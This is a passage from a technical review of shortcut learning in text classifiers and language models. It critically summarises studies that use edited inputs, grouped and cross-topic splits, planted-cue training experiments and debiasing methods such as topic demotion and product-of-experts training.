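The researchers interpret the drops for OLMo-2 and GPT-4o as evidence that these models rely on syntax, and Llama 4 Maverick's steady scores on inference as a sign that it memorised answers. However, they counted a template as "same-area" if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as "other-area" if it didn't. A template that was hard for some unrelated reason would therefore be counted as other-area, and its synonym version would probably be hard too. Some of the scores may also rest on very few prompts. For example, all four of Llama 4 Maverick's same-area scores on tweets are multiples of one sixth. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these instructions.

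The antonym versions of the inference task call for something like the opposite of the usual label, yet a response counts as correct if it gives the usual one. GPT-4o gave the usual label 89% of the time with antonyms, compared with 44% with synonyms, so it can't have been following the instruction closely. It may have recognised the sentence pattern, or worked out the usual task from the list of possible labels.

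### Deleting mentions of alcohol and smoking

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether patients' social history notes reported current or past drug use. They measured the false positive rate, the share of notes with no recorded drug use for which the model reported some. For Llama 3.1 70B, prompted without examples, this rate was 66% for patients who drank or used to drink and 29% for other patients. For smoking, the rates were 61% and 30%.

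Drinkers' notes may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the mention of alcohol causes the errors. To test this, the researchers deleted the mentions and ran the models again. The false positive rate fell from 66% to 55% for drinkers, but also from 29% to 25% for the others. The table shows the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

| Model | Gap in original notes | Gap without alcohol mentions |
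|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 37 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples | 37 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 20 | 15 |
| Llama3-Med42 70B, a medical model | 51 | 37 |
| Qwen 72B | 16 | 7 |

Sakib and colleagues conclude that the mentions bias the models, and the deletions support this. But in four of the five cases, most of the gap remained. Mentions of smoking, which the edit left in, may account for some of it. Deleting those instead only narrowed Llama 3.1 70B's gap between smokers and others from 31 points to 30. It would also help to test deleting unrelated words from the same notes, since any deletion might change the error rate a little.

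Better prompts reduced the errors more than they reduced the gap between the two groups. Instructions not to infer one behaviour from another lowered Llama 3.1 70B's false positive rate to 41% for drinkers and 5% for the others, leaving a gap of 35 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave rates of 34% and 7%.

Without examples, the same model also made false reports more often about male drinkers (71%) than female drinkers (54%). The researchers compared existing notes without editing the patient's sex, so other differences between the notes could explain the gap. Changing "he" to "she" and nothing else would be a better test.

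### Side effects of an edit

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the end of hypotheses. The phrase is always true, so the right answer stays the same, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. The model may be relying on negation, which often signals a contradiction in such datasets. But much of the drop could come from the strangeness of the text, because accuracy also fell, to 67%, when the researchers added phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", to the premise five times. If an added phrase gives the colour of grass, a careful reader might also object that a premise about something else doesn't establish it.

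Human editors also leave patterns that a model can detect. BERT could tell Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews from the originals 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The edited reviews were also easier to classify, perhaps because editors kept inserting the same obvious words, such as "great" and "bad". The word-count model reached 91% accuracy when trained and tested on edited reviews, compared with 80% for originals. When trained only on edited reviews, it classified just 58% of the originals correctly. Such training could teach a model reversed cues, such as that "horror" means a positive review, because the positive edited reviews began as negative ones.

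Language models can edit text much faster than people can, but each has a recognisable style, so texts rewritten by one model are likely to share features that the originals lack. Yuan and colleagues used a model to rewrite premises in the style of the Bible, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. The drop might be due to the new style or to meaning lost in the rewriting.

Researchers can separate these effects by having the same model rewrite every text twice, once keeping the suspected cue and once changing it, and comparing the two rewrites, since both carry the model's style. People who haven't seen the original should also label the edited text, to check that it means what the researchers intended. Kaushik and colleagues did this for their inference items, with three workers per item, and discarded about 9% of the data.

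Even a clean edit tests only a cue that someone has thought of and knows how to change. A model could get every HANS item right and still rely on words like "nobody" in SNLI, because HANS doesn't test for them.

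## Tests on new topics, authors, places and periods

A shifted test, in which the link between cue and target differs from the training data, can expose cues that nobody has identified, because researchers only have to guess where the link might fail. For example, essays from one school may share dozens of small features that nobody could list, but most of those features stop helping a model predict the target when it is tested on essays from other schools.

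### Grouped splits

The simplest way to make a shifted test is to split the data by group instead of at random. Suppose we have 20 essays by each of 50 students, and want to predict from an essay whether its writer will finish university. If we set aside a random fifth of the essays for testing, about 16 by each student remain in the training set. A model can learn to recognise the students and repeat the label it saw for each. If we instead set aside all the essays by ten of the students, recognising students no longer helps the model on the test.

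The model could still recognise a school if other students from that school are in the training set. To remove this shortcut, we have to split by school. For cues that change over time, such as references to the news, we can train on earlier years and test on later ones. Each split exposes only the cues tied to the groups it separates. Grouping also leaves fewer independent test cases. The 200 test essays come from only ten students, so a score of 70% could easily be luck.

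A model that works from a prompt alone has no labelled training set to split. The nearest equivalent is to split by period and test the model on texts that appeared after its training, as Desai and colleagues did when they asked frontier models to identify who wrote a text.

Topic is an obvious shortcut in authorship attribution, the task of choosing a text's author from a list of candidates. If only one columnist writes about football, a model can identify that columnist from words like "goal" and "penalty". Researchers therefore train on some topics and test on others. They can't split the data by author, because the model needs examples of every candidate's writing.

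Accuracy on an authorship test depends on which texts are held out. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey updated in 2026, describes an experiment in which 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. Attribution was 94% accurate when the researchers held out one topic and 82% accurate when they held out one genre. On a German benchmark for judging whether two texts have the same author, F1 fell from 0.90 for texts written up to a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart.

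### Swapping topics between authors

A model that identifies authors may do badly on a new topic because it relied on the topics it was trained on, or because it never learned much about the authors' styles. In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) designed a test to separate these explanations. They used 508 articles by 13 *Guardian* writers on four topics. For each run, they split 12 of the writers into two groups of six. In the training set, the first group wrote on one topic, such as politics, and the second on another, such as society. In the test set, the groups swapped topics.

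A model that relied only on topic would attribute every test article to someone in the wrong group, because that group wrote about the topic in the training data. A model that recognized style poorly would also confuse writers within a group. The table shows average results over 100 arrangements of writers and topics. The last column gives accuracy on an ordinary new-topic test, with all 13 writers as candidates.

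| What the model uses | Correct | Wrong, same group | Wrong, other group | Correct, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 style measures | 63% | 16% | 21% | 61% |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72% | 12% | 17% | 71% |
| Word sequences | 63% | 8% | 30% | 78% |
| Word sequences, rarer words masked | 77% | 8% | 15% | 78% |
| BERT, one model per writer | 52% | 8% | 40% | 71% |
| Guessing | 8% | 42% | 50% | 8% |

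The style measures and the word sequences were equally accurate after the swap, but they made errors for different reasons. Six of the 11 possible wrong answers are in the other group, so 55% of errors would cross groups even if topic had no influence. For the style measures, 57% did, which suggests that these measures were mostly incomplete rather than misled by topic. The share was 79% for word sequences and over 80% for BERT.

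On the ordinary test, which uses new topics, BERT and the part-of-speech sequences did equally well. Relying on topic lowers scores less on that test, because a new topic isn't associated with any of the writers, whereas a swapped topic is associated with the wrong ones. BERT still identified 52% of the writers after the swap, so it must have learned something about style as well.

BERT is an old model and had only about ten training articles per writer, but there is a similar pattern in a more recent comparison in Wang's survey. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 0.87 on a collection where training and test texts shared topics, ahead of two systems based on hand-picked features (0.64 and 0.69). On a different collection with new topics, RoBERTa scored 0.19 and the other two each scored 0.29. The collections differ in more than topic, but that doesn't explain why the order reversed.

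### Masking topic words

Researchers can also hide the topic from the model. The masking in the table above, known as text distortion, replaces all but the most common words with asterisks. It cut the errors that crossed groups from 30% to 15% and left errors within groups at 8%. In this test, masking removed much of the influence of topic without any visible loss of information about style.

Text distortion treats all rare words alike, so a noun and a verb both become asterisks. Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, proposed a method that keeps more of the grammar. It works in three steps:

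1. Keep every word or phrase on a fixed list of items that say little about the topic, such as pronouns, prepositions, auxiliary verbs and "of course".
2. Replace each remaining noun, name, verb, adjective, adverb or numeral with a symbol for its part of speech. Numbers written as words stay.
3. Keep everything else, including punctuation and interjections such as "hmm".

POSNoise masks a text's topic by replacing content words with symbols for their parts of speech, so "Vivien laughed, of course, at the red house" becomes "§ Ø, of course, at the @ #". Halvani and Graner tested it on seven collections with six methods for judging whether two texts have the same author. It gave better results than text distortion in 34 of the 42 combinations, with gains in accuracy of up to 10%.

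Wang notes that, in most of the combinations, the methods did worse with POSNoise than with the original text, so the comparison doesn't show that masking is better than leaving the text alone. The methods may have done worse because they had been relying on topic, or because the mask removed real habits of style, such as preferring "terrific" to "great".

The effect also depends on which words the mask hides. In one experiment in the survey, hiding names raised a model's accuracy on new topics from 70% to 80%, while hiding common nouns barely changed it. On a collection of only film reviews, hiding common nouns lowered accuracy from 65% to 50%. Names therefore seem the safest words to remove. The nouns in the film reviews may have reflected the reviewers' favourite kinds of film or their habits of wording, and we can't tell which from the drop alone.

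### Measures of style that ignore topic

An alternative to masking words is to restrict a model to measures that don't vary with topic. Wang cites a result in which using 22 topic-neutral measures lowered accuracy at classifying topic from 79.5% to 49%, but lowered accuracy at identifying the author only from 96% to 93%.

In *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution*, Mikros and Argiri (2007) studied 200 Greek newspaper articles by two authors, each of whom had written 50 on culture and 50 on politics. They calculated 68 measures that researchers commonly assumed to be independent of topic, including sentence length, word length, vocabulary richness, and the frequencies of letters and common function words. A simple classifier using these measures identified the author 96% of the time. But it also told culture from politics 79.5% of the time, which means many of the measures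 did depend on topic.

Mikros and Argiri then tested each measure for the effects of author, topic and the interaction between them. They excluded four of the ten function words because these varied with topic. Average sentence length did not, but one author wrote longer sentences than the other about culture and shorter ones about politics, so they excluded it too. That left 22 measures that differed only by author. Judging by the published significance tests, 15 of these are the frequencies of single letters.

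The fall to 49% is less impressive because Mikros and Argiri chose the 22 measures for not separating the topics in these 200 articles, then tested them on the same articles. The same selection favours a high score for identifying authors. It would be fairer to choose the measures on one set of articles and test them on another, preferably about a third topic. Mikros and Argiri warn that the letters that vary with topic will differ unpredictably between collections, because each subject has its own vocabulary.

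Topic also couldn't have helped the original classifier identify the author, because both authors wrote equally often about each topic. The experiment therefore didn't remove a shortcut, but it suggests that measures containing little information about the topic can still contain a good deal about the author. Wang argues that no measure is topic-neutral in itself, and that neutrality also depends on how a system encodes and compares the measure and on which texts it is tested with.

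### New topics that resemble old ones

A split by topic works only if the test topics are really new. A popular benchmark for authorship verification (judging whether two texts have the same author) uses fan fiction, and a story's topic is the film, book or game it is based on. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, found splits with *X-Men: Evolution* in training and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test. The labels differ, but many of the characters are the same. They call this overlap topic leakage.

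Their remedy is to keep only topics that are unlike one another. A language model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the average of these vectors represents the topic. The first topic chosen is the one least similar to all the others. The method then repeatedly adds the topic with the lowest leakage score:

leakage score = average similarity to the chosen topics × highest similarity to any chosen topic

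The second factor rules out a topic that differs from most of the topics already chosen but is nearly identical to one of them. When the set reaches a preset size, the method discards the remaining topics, and an ordinary split by topic follows.

Sawatphol and colleagues compared 70 topics chosen this way with random sets of 70. To measure the remaining influence of topic, they built a model that receives only content words, with the most common words masked. This is the reverse of text distortion and a kind of partial-input baseline. The model's overall score, an average of four measures, fell from 0.874 on the random sets to 0.852 on the selected set. A model based on short character sequences scored almost the same on both (0.927 and 0.926). Rankings of the five models tested were also more consistent across splits, with an average correlation of 0.92 for the selected set and 0.86 for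 the random sets.

These are small improvements. The content-word model still had an AUROC of 0.95 on the selected topics, compared with 0.96 on the random ones. Some of that score may be legitimate, because authors choose different content words even on the same topic. But a high score on a "cross-topic" benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model ignores content.

It also doesn't guarantee success under larger changes. The best system on the fan-fiction benchmark reached an AUROC of 0.99 on unseen authors and topics. Wang contrasts this with AuthBench, a 2026 benchmark with texts in ten languages and 66 genres, on which researchers tested 47 neural models without further training. When the models searched a large pool for texts by the same author, the best one had a correct match among its top five only 26% of the time. But searching a pool is much harder than judging whether two texts share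 an author. On AuthBench's pairs, the best model had an error rate of about 8%.

### Political orientation

Claims that a model can infer something about people from their writing need the same kind of test. In the early 2010s, several papers reported that classifiers could tell Republicans from Democrats on Twitter with over 90% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, pointed out that the accounts in those studies belonged mostly to politicians and people who stated their politics in their profiles.

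Cohen and Ruths collected three new sets of accounts: 397 politicians, 1,837 active users who declared a political side in their profiles, and 262 "modest" users who sometimes mentioned politics but declared no side. Crowd workers labelled the modest users after reading up to ten political tweets by each. Even this group is easier to classify than the general population, since only about 3% of the initial 10,000 ordinary accounts had enough political content to qualify.

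They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on all three:

| Trained on | Politicians | Active users | Modest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Active users | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Modest users | 54% | 57% | 68% |
| Always guessing the larger party | 51% | 53% | 60% |

The text of the paper gives an accuracy of 11% instead of 66% for the classifier trained on politicians and tested on modest users. The 11% is probably an error, because a two-way classifier that is wrong 89% of the time would be 89% accurate with its answers reversed.

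Cohen and Ruths conclude that the classifiers don't transfer between types of user. The table supports this for some pairs. Politicians are easy to classify, yet a classifier trained on modest users does little better than guessing on them. But the fall from 91% to 66% has a different explanation. A classifier trained on modest users themselves reaches only 68%, so most of the fall comes from the new group being harder. We can divide any such drop into two parts:

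total drop = (score on old group − score of a model trained on new group) + (score of a model trained on new group − score of the transferred model)

Of the 25-point drop here, 23 points are due to harder data and 2 to failed transfer. Of the 19-point drop from politicians to active users, 7 points are due to harder data and 12 to failed transfer. This split is rough, because a model trained on more than 262 modest users might exceed 68%, which would increase the share due to failed transfer. Mistakes in the crowd workers' labels could also lower every score in that column.

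The modest users probably really are harder to classify. Republican and Democratic politicians shared 37% of their topics, compared with 61% for modest users of the two parties. Politicians also used strongly partisan hashtags in more of their tweets. A classifier can lose accuracy on ordinary people simply because their tweets contain less information about the label.

### Mental health

Models that detect depression from social media posts have also done much worse on new platforms. *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) found a substantial loss in performance between platforms and several confounders that could lead researchers to overestimate their models. In *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety* (2019), a model's predictions of depression from Facebook posts had a correlation of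 0.32 with survey scores. On Twitter users, the same model's correlation was 0.12, so it explained about 1% of the variance instead of 10%.

Models can also lose accuracy when the platform stays the same. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* that three depression datasets, all drawn from Reddit, differ in the forums they include, the period they cover and how their makers decided who was depressed.

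In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) report an even larger drop. They trained BERT and similar models to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. AUROC averaged over the four classes was about 0.98 on held-out posts from the same collection. For the three models that had not been trained on the source of the Reddit test data, it fell to 0.64–0.69 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter.

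The new datasets differed from the original in labels and length as well as platform. They had labels for emotions rather than mental health, so Pall and Yadav counted sadness as depression and anger as stress. A model that correctly found no sign of a clinical problem in an angry comment would be marked wrong. The texts were also much shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the original collection.

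Pall and Yadav then trained the models further on a tenth of the new data (625 Reddit comments and 286 tweets), and AUROC on the remainder rose by an average of 0.216. Much of the original drop therefore came from a mismatch between the old and new data that a few hundred examples could correct, not from texts too short to classify. Part of that mismatch is that the labels mean something different in the new data, so the drop is weak evidence that the models had learned platform-specific shortcuts. The models also have at most 125 million parameters, and a current large model might transfer better.

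### Cues that all the groups share

A model that does well on every new group may still be using a shortcut that works in all of them. Many depression datasets label people as depressed because they posted about having a diagnosis, a practice that *Then and Now* (2022) examines. People who announce a diagnosis in public may write more openly about their health than other depressed people do. A model could learn to detect that openness, and it would keep its accuracy on any platform where researchers chose the depressed users in the same way. Testing it on people with clinical diagnoses who had never mentioned them online would separate depression from that openness.

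The fan-fiction benchmark has a similar problem, which choosing different topics cannot fix. Wang reports that two texts by the same author tend to be more alike in topic than two texts by different authors, so the rule "similar content means the same author" can work even on topics the model has never seen. To remove this cue, researchers have to change how they pair the texts. In one experiment on Reddit comments, a model's AUROC was 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere on the site, but 0.58 when both comments in each of those pairs came from the same conversation.

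## Training experiments that plant or remove a cue

Researchers who build their own training data can train two models on datasets that differ only in how strongly one cue is correlated with the target. A consistent difference between the models must then come from the cue. Researchers can also raise the cue's strength in steps and see whether reliance on it rises. These experiments give more direct evidence of what causes a shortcut than any check on a finished model. Testing a model on new topics or platforms, for example, doesn't isolate one cue, because the old and new data usually differ in many ways at once.

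### Sharing content between styles

A style classifier can score well by recognising subjects if each style in its dataset goes with different subjects. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) controlled this link using English translations of the Bible, which word the same passages differently. The model reads five consecutive verses and predicts which translation they come from. The intended signal is the translation's style, and the incidental cue is the content.

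Liu and colleagues call the amount of content that the translations share the overlap, α:

α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

S is the translation and C is the passage. The entropy H(S) is our uncertainty about the translation before we know anything about the text. The mutual information I(C;S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know the passage. So α is the share of the uncertainty that remains.

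Suppose each of two translations supplies 100 passages, of which 40 are the same in both. H(S) is 1 bit, because the two translations are equally common. Knowing the passage leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the translation for the 80 texts from shared passages, and none for the other 120. The average over all 200 texts is 0.4 bits, so I(C;S) is 0.6 bits and α is 0.4. In this design, α is the share of each translation's passages that the other translation also supplies.

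The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa at six levels of overlap and tested each model at all six. These are some of the accuracies for two translations:

| Overlap in training | Tested at overlap 0 | Tested at overlap 0.4 | Tested at overlap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.5% | 81.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 84.8% | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 86.7% |
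| 1 | 87.4% | 88.6% | 86.7% |

The model trained with no shared content scored 94.9% on matching data but 55.3% when content no longer helped. Guessing would give 50%, so it kept only 12% of its score above chance. The model trained on fully shared content scored between 85.9% and 88.6% at all six levels. The model with the highest score in the table therefore learned the least about style, even though its training texts also differed in style.

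The first model can't have succeeded by memorising passages, because no passage appears in both the training and the test data. But the researchers assigned the unshared passages in sequence, so each translation probably supplied a different part of the Bible. The model could have learned to tell, say, laws and genealogies from letters and parables. If they had assigned the passages at random, α would have been the same, but the content of the training passages would not have helped with new ones. So α alone doesn't determine how useful the shortcut is.

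Liu and colleagues measured how much content each classifier kept by freezing it and recording its internal representations of the same passages in two translations. They trained a linear map for each translation to bring matching passages close together, then checked whether each passage's nearest neighbour was the same passage in the other translation. This was true for more than 70% of passages with the classifier trained at zero overlap, and for fewer than 10% with the one trained on fully shared content. All the classifiers started with a high match rate because of RoBERTa's pretraining. The zero-overlap classifier mostly kept it, while those trained at high overlap gradually lost it.

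The collapse was nearly total partly because the researchers left out translations with very archaic or simplified language, which a classifier could have recognised easily. With three to five translations, the zero-overlap models kept 42% to 56% of their score above chance.

### Planting words, styles and subjects

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted seven kinds of cue in reviews and online comments. The simplest was the word "honestly". They deleted it from a set of Yelp reviews, then inserted it into 0% of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews and so on, up to 100% of the five-star reviews. They tested the fine-tuned models on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed.

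The second cue was any of 15 phrases that mean "honestly", and the third was an opening sentence that named either a country or a city. For the two style cues, Llama 2 70B rewrote the texts, using formal or casual language for one and writing like Shakespeare or Hemingway for the other. The last two cues were in beer reviews, where the target was the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). For one, the researchers added a comment on either aroma or appearance. For the other, they added an aroma comment with the same rating as the palate.

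The table shows results for comments labelled with one of four emotions. Each cell gives the average F1 across the emotions, first with the training pattern and then with that pattern reversed.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.834 → 0.353 | 0.761 → 0.442 | 0.714 → 0.485 |
| Phrases meaning "honestly" | 0.826 → 0.489 | 0.656 → 0.572 | 0.765 → 0.574 |
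| Country or city | 0.845 → 0.418 | 0.740 → 0.721 | 0.778 → 0.767 |
| Formal or casual | 0.805 → 0.313 | 0.707 → 0.348 | 0.735 → 0.421 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.642 → 0.192 | 0.573 → 0.259 | 0.569 → 0.202 |

The Llama models relied heavily on style but hardly at all on the country or city, possibly because the place name is in its own sentence while style runs through the whole text. Scores with the two authors' styles were low even when the cue was helping, so the rewriting may also have made the emotions less clear, which would make any cue more useful.

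Larger or newer models were not reliably more robust to these cues. On Yelp reviews with "honestly", Llama 2 13B fell from 0.723 to 0.161, while the 7B version fell only from 0.514 to 0.472. With aroma comments that matched the palate rating, Llama 3 8B fell from 0.667 to 0.441, while Llama 2 7B fell only from 0.797 to 0.772.

The researchers also varied the strength of each cue, and weaker cues usually produced smaller gaps. For "honestly", they multiplied all the insertion rates by the same number, which makes the word rarer without changing how well it predicts the rating when it appears. If all five ratings are equally common, 40% of the reviews that contain the word have five stars, whatever the multiplier. The experiment therefore shows the effect of making a cue rarer, but provides less evidence about cues that are often wrong.

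Mateos Salles's thesis *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (2026) studies LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In one experiment, Mateos Salles inserted a date token (a token is a word or part of a word) into every training text of one class, to make the token as predictive as possible. When all 25,000 test texts also contained the token, the model assigned 24,686 of them to that class, compared with 14,003 for a model fine-tuned on clean data. When the token was linked to the other class instead, the model assigned 24,488 texts to that other class.

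Models with more added weights relied more on the inserted token when each affected text contained only one, but they usually relied less on the tokens when these made up 10% of each affected text. On film reviews, the tokens raised the smallest model's accuracy by 20 points with the fewest added weights and by 7 points with the most. Llama 3 8B's accuracy with and without the tokens differed by about one point or less at every setting. But a model that already classifies nearly every clean review correctly can't improve much when a helpful token is added, so a small difference doesn't show that the model ignores the token. Inserting the token into texts of the wrong class is a better test.

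### Cues in prompt examples

A cue can also enter through the solved examples in a prompt, with no change to the model's weights. If every positive example in a prompt happens to contain the word "overall", the model might label any new text containing that word as positive. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that language models tend to exploit such cues in both classification and extraction tasks.

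Larger models did so more than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers. This may be because larger models are better at picking up patterns from a few examples, and nothing in the prompt shows which pattern the writer intended. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones. But when Mateos Salles planted visual cues in prompt examples for models that read both images and text, the models did not pick up a coherent shortcut.

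This kind of shortcut is easy to check for without retraining the model. We can rewrite the handful of examples so that the suspected cue appears equally often with each label, and see whether the model's answers change.

### Modelling the text or only the label

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate how probable each label is given the text. A generative classifier estimates how probable the whole text would be under each label and picks the label that makes the text most probable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), Li, Kumar and Pathak argued that this approach resists shortcuts because a model that has to account for the whole input can't rely on the easiest cue alone.

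Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, dispute this for text and point out that most of the earlier evidence came from images. By Bayes' rule, perfect generative and discriminative classifiers would give the same answers, so the dispute is about how imperfect ones fail. A generative model also has to account for the cue. If most positive reviews in training are in slang, the model will assign a low probability to a positive review in Shakespearean English under the label "positive". It may then choose "negative" even though the sentiment is clear.

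The researchers' most controlled experiment compared two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data. One feature was the signal, another was a cue that matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. As they added noise features, the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only a little. The cue may not explain the generative network's whole drop, because that network also had to model the noise.

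Kasa and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite film reviews so that 90% of the positive ones were in Gen Z slang and 90% of the negative ones in Shakespearean English. They measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of style and sentiment. On the worst combination, a generative classifier built on GPT-2 scored close to zero, and BERT, a discriminative classifier, scored about 27%. Guessing would give 50%, so both relied heavily on style. The paper also reports overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. The texts used for that figure must have kept most of the link between style and sentiment, because if the four groups were equal in size, 27% in one of them would limit BERT's overall accuracy to 82%.

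BERT and GPT-2 also differ in other ways, so comparing two versions of GPT-2 is more informative. In the generative version, the label comes before the text, and the model scores the whole text under each label. In the version Kasa and colleagues call pseudo-generative, the label comes after the text, and the model only has to predict it as the next word. The task was to detect toxic comments, some of which mention groups such as Muslims or women. When the models had about 120 million parameters and no pretraining, the generative version reached 37% accuracy on the worst group and the pseudo-generative version reached 54%. When the models were pretrained, the generative version reached 33%, the pseudo-generative version 41%, and BERT 45%.

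The researchers trained each of these text models with a single random seed, so small differences mean little. But the results are good evidence that modelling the whole text doesn't prevent shortcuts. A chatbot prompted for a label also reads the text first, so it is more like the pseudo-generative version.

### Retraining without the cue

The example with 1,000 texts showed that removing a cue only from the test data can understate how well a model can do the task without it, so researchers also need to retrain the model on data that lacks the cue.

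Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (*Topics to Avoid*, 2019) did both for native-language identification, the task of telling a writer's first language from their English. They trained a classifier on about 260,000 Reddit posts from forums about Europe, written by speakers of ten languages. It was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. But the words most strongly associated with each language were mostly about places and politics, such as "Stockholm" for Swedish.

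When the researchers masked the top 20 words for each language in the test posts, accuracy fell to 32.8%. It was 38.7% when they also masked those words in the training posts and retrained the classifier. Measured above chance, these scores are 54% and 68% of the original classifier's accuracy on unmasked posts.

Masking removes only the words on the list. To reduce the influence of topic more generally, Kumar and colleagues used adversarial training:

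1. Score each text by how strongly its words are associated with each native language, as a stand-in for its topic.
2. Train a second network, the adversary, to predict these scores from the classifier's internal representation of the text.
3. Train the classifier to predict the native language while making the adversary's output the same for every topic.
4. Repeat with a new adversary, while continuing to use the old ones.

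The last step is necessary because a representation that keeps one adversary from predicting the topic can still encode it in a form that a new adversary can learn to detect.

The researchers tested this method on Reddit and on English essays by speakers of 11 other languages. For the essays, they held out one essay question at a time.

| Classifier | Essays, familiar questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, European forums | Reddit, other forums |
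|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Topic demoted | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

Demoting the topic helped with new essay questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. The paper concludes that the method generalises better, but on Reddit it did worse than the ordinary classifier even in the other forums, probably because Swedes mention Sweden there too, so the cue still helped. With the top 20 words masked in those posts, the topic-demoted classifier did slightly better (21.6% against 21.0%).

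The demotion was also incomplete, since masking the same words in posts from the European forums still lowered the classifier's score by 10 points. It may also remove some of the intended signal, because it treats any word associated with a native language as a sign of topic. The list for German includes "also", which means "so" in German and may reflect the writer's first language rather than the topic.

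### Product-of-experts training

Product-of-experts training leaves the cue in the data but discourages the main model from learning it. Researchers first train a model that sees only the cue, such as the hypothesis without the premise. They then train the main model on the combined prediction of the two:

combined probability of a label ∝ cue-only model's probability × main model's probability

After training, they discard the cue-only model and use the main model alone.

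Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and so the cue-only model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two labels 0.05. If "contradiction" is right, its combined probability is already 0.9 when the main model has no preference, so the main model has little left to learn. If "entailment" is right, the main model has to give "entailment" a probability of about 0.90 to bring its combined probability up to 0.5. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples whose labels the cue doesn't predict.

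Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, applied interpolated learning to BERT trained on MultiNLI. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.7% on HANS, which penalises reliance on word overlap, but fell from 84.9% to 83.8% on ordinary items. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite similar results in *MiMu*, with a gain of 6.4 points on HANS and a loss of up to 2.4 points on ordinary items.

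Training that improves a model on one kind of item can make it worse on another. Zhao and colleagues also report results for PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, where the task is to say whether the two sentences mean the same. An ordinary BERT model correctly classified 85% of the pairs with the same meaning and 23% of the pairs with different meanings. Product-of-experts training changed these figures to 71% and 50%. The average rose only from 54% to 60%, because the model had also become more inclined to answer "different".

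Product-of-experts training doesn't erase the cue from the model. Korakakis and colleagues found that probes could extract word overlap more easily after this training than after ordinary training.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports a smaller loss of accuracy, from 89.3% to 89.1% on SNLI. Agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. The drop in agreement is hard to interpret. A model that was always right would agree with the hypothesis-only model at a rate equal to that model's accuracy, which the paper gives as both 45.8% and 57.7%.

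Mathew's formula also differs from a product of experts. It gives an example less weight the more confident the hypothesis-only model is, even when that model is wrong. It therefore plays down examples where the cue makes that model confident in the wrong label, which matter most in product-of-experts training.

### Several cues, or unknown ones

These methods require knowing the cue in advance to decide what to mask, what counts as topic, or what the cue-only model should see. The same problem arises when debiasing reward models, which score chatbot answers during training.

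One way around this is to use a weak model to find the examples that contradict a cue. Small models tend to learn the easiest features, so many of their mistakes are on examples where those features predict the wrong label. Korakakis and colleagues train such a model and note which training examples it gets right and wrong. While training the main model, they mix the representation of each example the weak model got right with that of an example it got wrong that has the same label. The example it got wrong contributes at most half of the mixture.

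BERT trained this way reached 84.6% on ordinary items and 75.6% on HANS, compared with 69.7% on HANS for product-of-experts training. The weak model's mistakes included about 95% of the MultiNLI training examples known to contradict the cue. Some of its other mistakes may have been on examples that were mislabelled or hard for a different reason.

HANS tests for a known cue, even though the training method can be used without identifying that cue. The gain was smaller on datasets from new sources that don't target a particular cue, where the same method raised average accuracy by 3.1 points, from 69.3% to 72.4%.

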